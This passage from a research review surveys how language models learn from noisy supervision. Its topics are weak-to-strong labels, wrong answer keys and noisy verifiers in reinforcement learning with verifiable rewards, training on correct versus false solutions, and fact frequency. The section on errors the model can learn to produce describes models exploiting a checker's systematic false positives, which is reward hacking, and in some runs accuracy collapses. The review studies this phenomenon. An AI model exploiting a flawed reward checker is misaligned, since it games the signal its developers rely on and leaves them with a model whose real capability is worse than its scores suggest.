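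The table also shows that PGR can be high even when the labels add little. With unfiltered labels, OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 83 per cent, mostly because it was already far better than its teacher before any fine-tuning. The labels added only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's own starting point, which gives 12 per cent.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the student's knowledge to judge the labels. They trained Qwen3-4B, the student, on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days.

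One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the probabilities the untrained student gives the replies. Suppose the student gives reply A a probability of 0.9, and the teacher's label favours B. If the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time on such examples, the odds of A against B are $0.9\times0.3$ to $0.1\times0.7$, so A's probability falls to 0.79. If the teacher is right 95 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.32. Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's activations that seems to track truth, and gives less weight to labels that conflict with it.

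The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and got a PGR score for each, so correct labels guided the choice of method, though not the training itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, where the student's own untrained judgements were much weaker. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, it brought no significant gain. They say this was because the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect that a better way of questioning the model would have produced stronger preferences.

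## Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, models learned to reproduce labels that came from people, rules or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the labels only determine which of them earn a reward. Developers widely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve the reasoning of language models. In RLVR, a program scores the answers, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Answer keys and checking programs both contain errors, and researchers disagree about how much harm these errors do.

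### How a wrong key affects training

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the program accepts it and 0 if not. The training program then compares each reward with those of the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for that question and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative one less probable. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

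Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model's eight attempts give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The advantage each attempt receives depends on which answer the key lists as correct.

| Answer key | Advantage of "12" | Advantage of "15" | Advantage of "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | +0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

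If the key is 15, training makes that mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. If the key is 40, no attempt matches it, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. Cross-entropy training, by contrast, raises a label's score most when the model gives that label almost no probability.

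A wrong answer key can have a large effect on training even if the model rarely matches it. If one attempt in 16 matches, the standard deviation of the rewards is small, and dividing by it gives that attempt an advantage of 3.87.

### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that wrong keys worked nearly as well as correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had given extra pretraining in mathematics. To create wrong keys, they labelled each training problem with the model's own most common answer and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. They tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, and it solved 49.4 per cent of them before RLVR.

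| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

Training on wrong answers came within 5 points of training on correct ones. Shao and colleagues suggested two reasons. Many wrong keys were close to the correct answer, so the attempts that matched them may have contained mostly sound reasoning. To match any key, the model also has to finish its working and state an answer the program can read, and learning to do that is useful in itself.

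Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found another reason: some of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, including eight in a random sample of 20. Some problems have several valid answers, but the official key lists only one. In other cases the checking program hadn't recognised a correct answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, for every correct answer to each problem. They then compared these answers with the supposedly wrong keys, using a program and another language model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset and left 12,769 problems.

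After training on the remaining problems, the same Qwen model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with correct answer keys. It scored 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for using the expected format, so the wrong answers seem to have taught it nothing useful beyond that format.

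The two results, gaps of 5 and 9 points, are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. They also come from separate sets of training runs, so the correct answers in the original dataset may not explain the whole difference. But the corrected experiment removes the main reason to think that wrong keys are nearly harmless.

The wrong keys were easy for the model to match because they were its own mistakes. It earned 149 per cent more reward on average than with correct keys, and its answers became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. When the model was allowed several attempts per problem, the share it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training.

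Random keys did more damage. When the keys were random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most of these keys match no attempt and have no effect. The drop may come from the few that do match, because an attempt that matches by chance gets a very large advantage.

Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong keys with correct ones. The average loss of accuracy over five sets of problems rose steadily, from 1.5 points with 10 per cent wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100 per cent. They found no harmless noise rate. With 50 per cent wrong keys, they tried five modified versions of GRPO, including one that was designed to correct for noise and given the true noise rate. None was consistently better than ordinary GRPO.

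To test the effect of human errors, they used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked a random sample of 600 items by hand, with one person proposing each correction and another verifying it, and found errors in 372 (62 per cent). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected sample. Training on the corrected sample raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on a test set that had also been manually corrected. This is probably their most practically relevant result, because the errors were real and the models came from several developers.

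### Rewards unrelated to the answer

The 21.4-point gain from random rewards is harder to explain than the gain from wrong keys, because random rewards carry no information about the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in RLVR, describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far an update can change the probability of each piece of text. Random rewards cancel out on average, but clipping does not affect all text equally, and it reinforces what the model already does often. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote computer code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers, and those answers were right much more often than the others. After training on random rewards, it did so in more than 90 per cent. Without clipping, the gain did not reliably appear.

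Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random ones, reversed ones and rewards for the model's most common wrong answers. On problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

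*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It reports that random rewards also improve models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. It proposes instead that strong models can improve even without informative rewards.

The gains seem to depend on skills or answers that the model had before RLVR, though the question remains open. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. Their revised 2026 abstract no longer includes the wrong-key result, and they now warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

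### When noisy rewards still favour correct answers

Whether a noisy checker helps or harms should depend on whether it rewards correct attempts more often than wrong ones. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it accepts a wrong attempt, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct attempt therefore earns an average reward of $1-\text{FNR}$, and a wrong one earns $\text{FPR}$. The difference is

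$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

According to Gupta and Joshi, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers to MATH-500 problems and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.896. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.502.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does with this difference. Subtracting the group's mean reward lowers both averages equally, so the gap between them is still $J$. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the gap to $J/\sigma$, which has the same sign. If $p$ is the probability that an attempt is wrong and $k$ sets the speed of learning, the simplest version of their model gives

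$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-k\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero and the model learns. When $J$ is zero, $p$ does not change systematically, and when $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards one. The right-hand side is also zero when $p=1$, because the model then produces no correct answers for the checker to reward.

Of the ten copies of the question, seven have the correct key A and three have the wrong key B. If the model answers A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its average reward is $0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$. This is highest at $q=1$, so the model should learn to answer A every time, whereas cross-entropy training would teach it to answer A 70 per cent of the time. The slope of 0.4 is $J$, since the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.3. If the counts were reversed, $J$ would be −0.4 and the model should learn to answer B every time.

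Noise slows learning even when $J$ is positive. With a perfect checker, the model's error rate eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. If the checker rejects some correct answers, the error rate falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Cutting it to a tenth then takes about ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many with a perfect checker. A training run of fixed length can therefore produce a worse model, even though the noise would do no harm in the long run.

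Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs and adding random errors to the checker's verdicts. As predicted, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. At the same $J$ of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives but 14.6 per cent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 per cent without noise.

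The formula suggests why. When most attempts are wrong, frequent false positives make the rewards vary more, which raises $\sigma$ and slows learning. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also varied the two rates separately, found no consistent difference between their effects. The best score during training was 0.896 with 5 per cent false positives and 50 per cent false negatives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. With 15 per cent false positives and 50 per cent false negatives, it was 0.860, compared with 0.886 with the rates swapped. Nearly all of these scores come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

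### Random flips and wrong keys

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that training could still work when the checker was often wrong. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40 per cent of the questions, so that correct attempts got 0 and wrong ones got 1. The model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent when no rewards were reversed and about 5 per cent before training. Training failed when rewards were reversed on 50 per cent of the questions.

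This fits the formula. If a share $\eta$ of the rewards is flipped, both error rates equal $\eta$, so $J=1-2\eta$, which is 0.2 at 40 per cent flips and zero at 50 per cent. The same factor determines how much label noise narrows the gap between a good classifier and a bad one.

Lv and colleagues suggest instead that attempts with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. As evidence, they rewarded the model only for using common reasoning phrases, without checking its answers, and its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.21 per cent before declining. Both explanations may be partly right. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at reasoning, was much less tolerant, and Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed at 30 per cent flips, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

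A wrong key is not the same as a flipped reward. A flip rewards every wrong attempt at a question, whereas a wrong key rewards only the attempts that give one particular answer. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects all correct attempts, so the false-negative rate is 1. The false-positive rate is the share $m$ of wrong attempts that match the key, so $J=-m$. In the example with the key 15, two of the three wrong attempts matched, and $J$ was −0.67. If a share $\tau$ of all keys is wrong and the rest are correct, then on average

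$$J=(1-\tau)-\tau m,$$

which is positive as long as $\tau$ is below $1/(1+m)$. If wrong attempts are spread evenly over $s$ answers and the key is one of them, then $m=1/s$ and the limit is $s/(s+1)$, the same as for an ideal classifier with errors spread over $s$ labels.

Maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so $m$ is often small. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used a model's own most common answers as keys. Only 37 per cent of the keys were correct at first, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct, because wrong attempts rarely matched a wrong key.

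However, the average $J$ doesn't predict what Zhu and Kang found. When 50 per cent of the keys are wrong, $J$ can't be negative, and the model should eventually do as well as it does with correct keys, unless every wrong attempt matches the key. Instead, the model stayed more than 3 points behind on MATH-500. When all the keys are wrong, $J$ is negative and accuracy should collapse, but the model did about as well as it did with format rewards.

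The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. But the errors from a wrong key also depend on the question, and the model can learn a different answer to each question. So it may learn general skills from the correct keys and still memorise some of the wrong ones. Even when all the keys are wrong, it can learn useful habits, such as finishing its answers.

Yang and colleagues observed this mixture directly when they trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, half of which had wrong answer keys, and tracked how often its most common answer was truly correct. At first, accuracy rose at a similar rate on questions with correct and wrong keys, because skills learned from the correct keys carried over. Later, accuracy on the questions with wrong keys fell behind. Image classifiers go through the same two stages when some of their labels are wrong.

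Yang and colleagues used the early stage to repair keys during training. If the model's most common answer to a question stays the same and becomes more frequent, their method replaces the key with that answer. With half the keys wrong and inactive, repairs raised the average score on six sets of maths problems from 36.1 to 44.9 per cent. This is about the same as the 44.5 per cent reached without repairs when only 10 per cent of the keys were wrong. The method is unlikely to fix the keys that Shao and colleagues used, because each of those was already the model's most common answer.

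Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answers, but report more tolerance than Zhu and Kang. In most of their settings, training with up to 30 per cent noise gave results close to those with clean keys. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 per cent in mathematics and science. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as close, since Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points at 10 per cent noise.

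Llama models did worse at high noise rates, although they earned nearly the same rewards during training no matter how many answer keys were wrong, apparently because they were memorising the keys. Rahman and colleagues found that such models often reached the rewarded answer through steps that didn't support it. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning before RLVR made it more tolerant of wrong keys, which suggests that the difference between the families comes from their earlier training.

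### Errors the model can learn to produce

A checker's error rate can also change during training, because the model's answers change. Suppose a checker accepts any answer with a certain feature, even if the answer is wrong, and only 1 per cent of the model's wrong answers have the feature at first. The false-positive rate is then 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, so the checker looks nearly perfect. Answers with the feature always earn a reward, so training makes them more common. Once every answer has the feature, the false-positive rate is 1, $J$ is 0, and the checker no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

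Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by training two small language models to add and subtract decimals. They had a perfect checker for this task and could add errors of any kind to it. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final accuracy. Some systematic false negatives had the same result, because the model learned to avoid the kind of answer that the checker wrongly rejected.

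Systematic false positives had much worse effects. In some runs, accuracy rose, then levelled off well below that of clean training. In one of these, the false-positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every attempt earned a reward and the model had little left to learn from. In other runs, accuracy collapsed because the behaviour that earned the reward replaced correct reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6 per cent for clean training, 64.3 per cent for one run that levelled off and 0.6 per cent for one that collapsed.

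The checker's initial error rate didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur, and some checkers with a very low initial false-positive rate caused a complete collapse. A better predictor was how often the model already showed the rewarded behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour raised its advantage. When the checker accepted the behaviour only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using one on every second step.

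Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that how much harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Random errors mostly slow learning, because no behaviour reliably produces them and they tend to cancel out. If the model can learn to produce an error, its progress can stop or reverse. Systematic errors that it can't exploit, such as wrong keys for individual questions, reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

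This explains most of the conflict between Lv and colleagues, who used random flips, and Zhu and Kang, who based their wrong keys on the model's own mistakes. How to classify the wrong keys is debatable, though. The model did exploit them in one sense, since it earned far more reward from its own wrong answers than from correct keys. But it couldn't find a single behaviour that earned a reward on every question, which may be why its accuracy fell by about 9 points instead of collapsing.

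The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen and Llama models often respond differently to the same errors, so the amount of noise that Qwen models tolerate may be a poor guide to how much other models can tolerate.

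## Language models trained on right and wrong solutions to the same problems

Ordinary language-model training has no answer key or checking program. The model learns to reproduce its training text, so if the text contains both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the model learns from both. Krestnikov trained language models from scratch on such text to test whether they assign correct solutions more probability than their frequency alone would predict.

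A program generated the training text, which contains multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives with step-by-step solutions. Algebra software checked the answers. The main dataset has 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The models use GPT-2's basic design but have only 3.5 to 86 million parameters, and they process text one character at a time. They were trained on no other text, so they could not have learned the correct rules elsewhere.

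One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and gets 2x + 15. In the random-error dataset, the wrong solution contains a plausible slip that varies from problem to problem, and the answer here might be 2x + 11. In the false-rule dataset, the wrong solutions to all problems of one type contain the same mistake. For brackets, the false rule is to multiply only the first term, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5. A model can learn this rule and apply it to new problems, just as it can learn the correct one.

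### Measuring a preference

Pair accuracy measures how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. It can be badly misleading. If half the training solutions to each problem are correct and the other half are split among several wrong ones, a model that only copies these frequencies will favour the correct solution in every comparison.

Krestnikov therefore lists every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem, then measures the correct answer's share $s$ of the total probability on the correct answer and the listed errors. If the training data contain one correct and one wrong solution per problem, a model with no preference scores 50 per cent (the null value). This holds whether the model has memorised the particular error in its data or has only learned what kinds of error occur, because the probabilities of the wrong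 answers add up to one half in both cases.

A share below 50 per cent is hard to interpret, since a model that can't do the arithmetic will give probability to wrong answers whatever its data contained. To estimate the size of this effect, Krestnikov trained models on related problems with only correct solutions, where the share should be 100 per cent. The share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. The smallest models could therefore have a small preference for correct answers that the measure doesn't show.

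The share also leaves out any probability on unlisted answers. If a model gave 50 per cent to the correct answer, 35 per cent to the listed errors and 15 per cent to other strings, its share would be 59 per cent. A share above one half therefore means that the model gives the correct answer more probability than the listed errors combined, but not necessarily more than half of its total probability.

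### Random errors and consistent false rules

The table shows the results for random errors in the main dataset, and the shares for both kinds of error in a second dataset where each problem has either a correct or a wrong solution, but not both.

| Parameters | Random errors, both solutions: pair accuracy | Random errors, both solutions: share | Random errors, one solution: share | False rule, one solution: share |
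|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

In the main dataset, only the largest model favoured correct answers over random errors, with a share of 59.0 per cent. The smaller models had high pair accuracy but no such preference. In the second dataset the preference appeared from 12 million parameters, so the size at which it begins depends on the data. The preference also depends on the test, since the share at 86 million parameters was only 45.5 per cent in a later experiment on problems the models had not seen in training.

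The extra nine points must come from how the network learns, because the loss can't explain them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its data, which here means a share of 50 per cent. A plausible reason for the preference is that one rule gives the correct answer to every problem of a type, while each random error has to be learned separately. Image classifiers similarly learn common patterns before individual wrong labels.

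The preference persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model's share was 36.1 per cent, compared with a null value of 20 per cent. Part of this gap came from differences in answer length, but the share was still 31.4 per cent when Krestnikov counted only problems whose right and wrong answers were equally long.

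By contrast, the models learned the consistent false rules about as well as the correct ones. In the main dataset, the share on correct answers was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent. Length is again the probable reason it was below half. The wrong answers were on average 0.58 characters shorter, as with 2x + 5 instead of 2x + 15, and an imperfect model loses a little probability at each character. Among answers of equal length, the share was 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

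When a false rule is more common than the correct one in the training data, the model gives the false solution the higher probability. Krestnikov varied the proportion of solutions that used the false rule and counted how often the smallest model did this. Pair accuracy is a fair measure because each problem has only one wrong answer.

| Solutions using the false rule | Problems on which the false solution wins |
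|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

Rolnick and colleagues found a similar tipping point in image classifiers when they made one wrong label as common as the right one.

The type of error also affects the answers a user would see. When the 86-million-parameter models generated their most probable solutions to 500 problems, those trained on random errors solved 52.8 per cent and those trained on the false rule solved 35.5 per cent. The gap was also at least 10 percentage points for the smaller models, even at sizes where the share in the main dataset showed no preference. As with pair accuracy, the correct answer can be the most probable simply because the wrong answers split the remaining probability.

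### The compression hypothesis

An early version of the paper, called *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, explained these results by compression. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ can be stored in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so lowering the cross-entropy loss is the same as finding a shorter code for the training data. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions and takes little space, whereas random errors must each be stored separately. A single false rule is as short as the correct one, so compression does not favour either.

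This account also predicts that the preference for correct answers will grow with the number of false rules. If the false solutions follow several rules, chosen at random for each problem, the data takes more space to describe because the description has to record which rule each problem uses. With ten rules, this adds about 3.3 bits per problem.

In the smallest model, Krestnikov found that the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 47.9 per cent with one false rule to 38.7 per cent with ten. Pair accuracy still rose, from about 47 to 88 per cent. With ten rules, the wrong answers split their half of the probability ten ways, so the correct answer beats each of them more often without becoming more probable itself.

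Another experiment used false rules that depended on 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants, so some rules took much more space to describe than others. The table gives the results at 86 million parameters, first against the one wrong answer in the data and then against all the wrong answers on the list.

| Constants in the false rule | Share against the one wrong answer used | Share against all possible wrong answers |
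|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

The rise in the middle column shows only that it became harder for the model to predict which wrong answer would appear. The right-hand column doesn't rise, so making the false rule more complicated gave the correct answer no advantage.

The rule in the top row is an exception to the finding about consistent false rules. It has only one constant and produces only one wrong answer per problem, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and even more in the smaller models. Length can't explain this, because the right and wrong answers were almost exactly the same length. Krestnikov doesn't know which property of the rule is responsible. So it would be too strong to say that models never discount a consistent falsehood.

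The false rules don't seem to need to be consistent with each other either. In one test with the smallest model, the false rule for addition gave results one too high and the false rule for subtraction gave results two too low, so adding a number and then subtracting it didn't return the original number. Pair accuracy was still 49.0 per cent, close to chance. A model can learn both rules and predict each wrong answer from the problem.

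Krestnikov has since withdrawn three claims: that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description, that it appears at every model size, and that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance. The current version presents compression as one possible interpretation and does not claim that the experiments measured it.

### When the model can predict the error

The results above suggest that a model discounts errors it can't predict. Krestnikov tested this directly by keeping the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changing only the method for choosing among them. The false answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus an offset from a ten-entry table. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the entry. For example, if that number in 12 × 13 is 13 and the entry for 3 is +4, the false answer is always 160 instead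 of 156. In harder versions, the entry depended on the sum of two or three last digits. In another, it depended on all the numbers in the problem, in a way that no model learned.

These models use Alibaba's Qwen3 design and have 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The table shows the share on the correct answer for problems they had not seen in training. The null value is 50 per cent or slightly above. Krestnikov did not run every combination.

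| How the data chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers (not learned) | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| From three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – | – | – |
| From two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – | – | – |
| From one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
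| One false rule for all problems | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The correct answer is above the null value when the model can't predict the error and below it when the model can predict the error from one digit. The choice based on all the numbers follows a fixed rule, but no model learned that rule, so it had the same effect as a random choice. Whether an error counts as random therefore depends partly on what the model can learn.

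The low share in the one-digit version looks more like uncertainty than confidence in the false rule. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer received 43.4 per cent of the probability overall, and about 64 per cent of the probability divided between it and the wrong answer that the rule selects. This implies that the selected wrong answer received roughly 24 per cent, and that roughly 32 per cent went to other errors on the list, which the rule would never produce for that problem.

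Krestnikov says the saved results can't show whether the models shifted towards the false system or were less sure of the arithmetic because the datasets didn't contain the same problems. The test also doesn't specifically support the compression hypothesis. An error that depends on one digit is easier to predict than a random one and takes less space to store, so either property could explain the result.

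The preference against random errors may also depend on the network's design. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters had a share of 51.2 per cent, which is almost no preference, while the Qwen3-style model of nearly the same size had a share of 56.8 per cent.

### False names in Wikipedia

Mathematics problems are unusual because a rule determines the right answer. Krestnikov tested whether the contrast carries over to ordinary prose by replacing the names, dates and numbers in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. One version used random replacements, while the other followed a fixed list, so that a given city, for instance, always became the same other city.

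With the fixed list, models of all four sizes gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of cases, so they had no preference for the true version. With random replacements, they preferred the original in 69.5 to 71.5 per cent of cases, but this figure is of little use. A typical paragraph had eight replacements, each with many possible values, so a model that only copied the frequencies would choose the original nearly every time.

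The share can't solve this problem, because there are too many possible false paragraphs to list. Krestnikov tried it on paragraphs with only one name to replace, where the list has about 2,800 entries. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true paragraphs had a share of 5.6 per cent, because the small probabilities of thousands of false versions added up to more than the large probability of the true one. The Wikipedia test therefore supports the finding about consistent falsehoods, but doesn't show whether models discount random ones in prose.

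### How often a fact appears

Many facts don't follow from any rule. A model has to learn that the capital of France is Paris from texts that mention it, so we expect the number of mentions to matter a great deal.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested this with OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that contain both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". After 400,000 training steps, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model answered correctly. The correlation was already as strong after 30,000 steps.

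A simple cut-off on the count can predict which facts the model will know. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, and guessing that the model knows every fact at or above it and none below was right for 82 per cent of facts. The same method was right for only 60 per cent in Spanish and 64 per cent in French. In languages other than English, the model often knew facts that were rare in that language, apparently because it had learned them in English. Names that look alike in both languages carried over most easily.

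*LMEnt* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia with every mention of a person, place or thing marked, which made it possible to compare different ways of counting mentions. The number of passages mentioning both a fact's subject and its answer predicted recall better than the number mentioning either one, and better than the subject's Wikipedia page views. Frequency didn't fully explain recall, though. The largest model sometimes forgot facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times since the previous checkpoint and learned others that had appeared at most ten times.

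Larger models need fewer mentions of a topic to recall it accurately. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in the quality of the references. In the formula they fitted, making a model ten times larger has the same effect on quality as making the topic about 1,600 times more common. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with a known size, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

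These correlations don't prove that repetition causes recall, since common facts may be easier to learn for other reasons. Experiments that change the training data give better evidence. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to an intermediate version of a model, altered documents in which the terms of a fact occur together, and repeated that part of the training. Their results support the link between terms occurring together and recall, but the documents they identified did not fully account for the model's recall. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes adding made-up facts to the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Since the facts were invented, truth can't have helped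 the models learn them.

In the most capable models, how often a fact appears in the training data seems to affect whether the model can recall it more than whether the model has stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the Wikipedia article it came from, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least viewed. Of the stored facts, it recalled 84.6 per cent from the most viewed pages and 63.3 per cent from the least viewed. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 11.3 points for the most viewed pages and 20.1 points for the least viewed. Page views are an imperfect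 stand-in for frequency in the training data, as *LMEnt* found, so the true gap may be different.

Most of this research tests only whether a model can recall a true fact, but for wrong data it matters more how a model chooses between competing answers. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment in which existing models were trained further on short biographies, where some institutions appeared more often with one person than with another. The models then had to choose between the two people based on a few clues. An institution that had appeared more often with the wrong person made them more likely to choose that person, and this effect grew with the imbalance in the training data. It had the same direction in all the models but was about ten times as strong in Mistral's Ministral as in Llama.

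## Statements from reliable and unreliable sources

Krestnikov's models had no way to discount a consistent false rule, because nothing in the text distinguished the false solutions from the correct ones. Real documents usually carry clues about their origin, such as the name of a website. If a site's claims often conflict with the rest of the data, a model could in principle learn less from its later claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found that language models do this to a small extent.

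### Two tags and two stages of training

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings, called aliases, and wrote six questions about each person, such as what the person did and when they were born. They also wrote definitions that link an alias to a name. Each definition has a tag that stands for its source. The tags are random strings too, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. We'll call the two main tags R, for reliable, and U, for unreliable.

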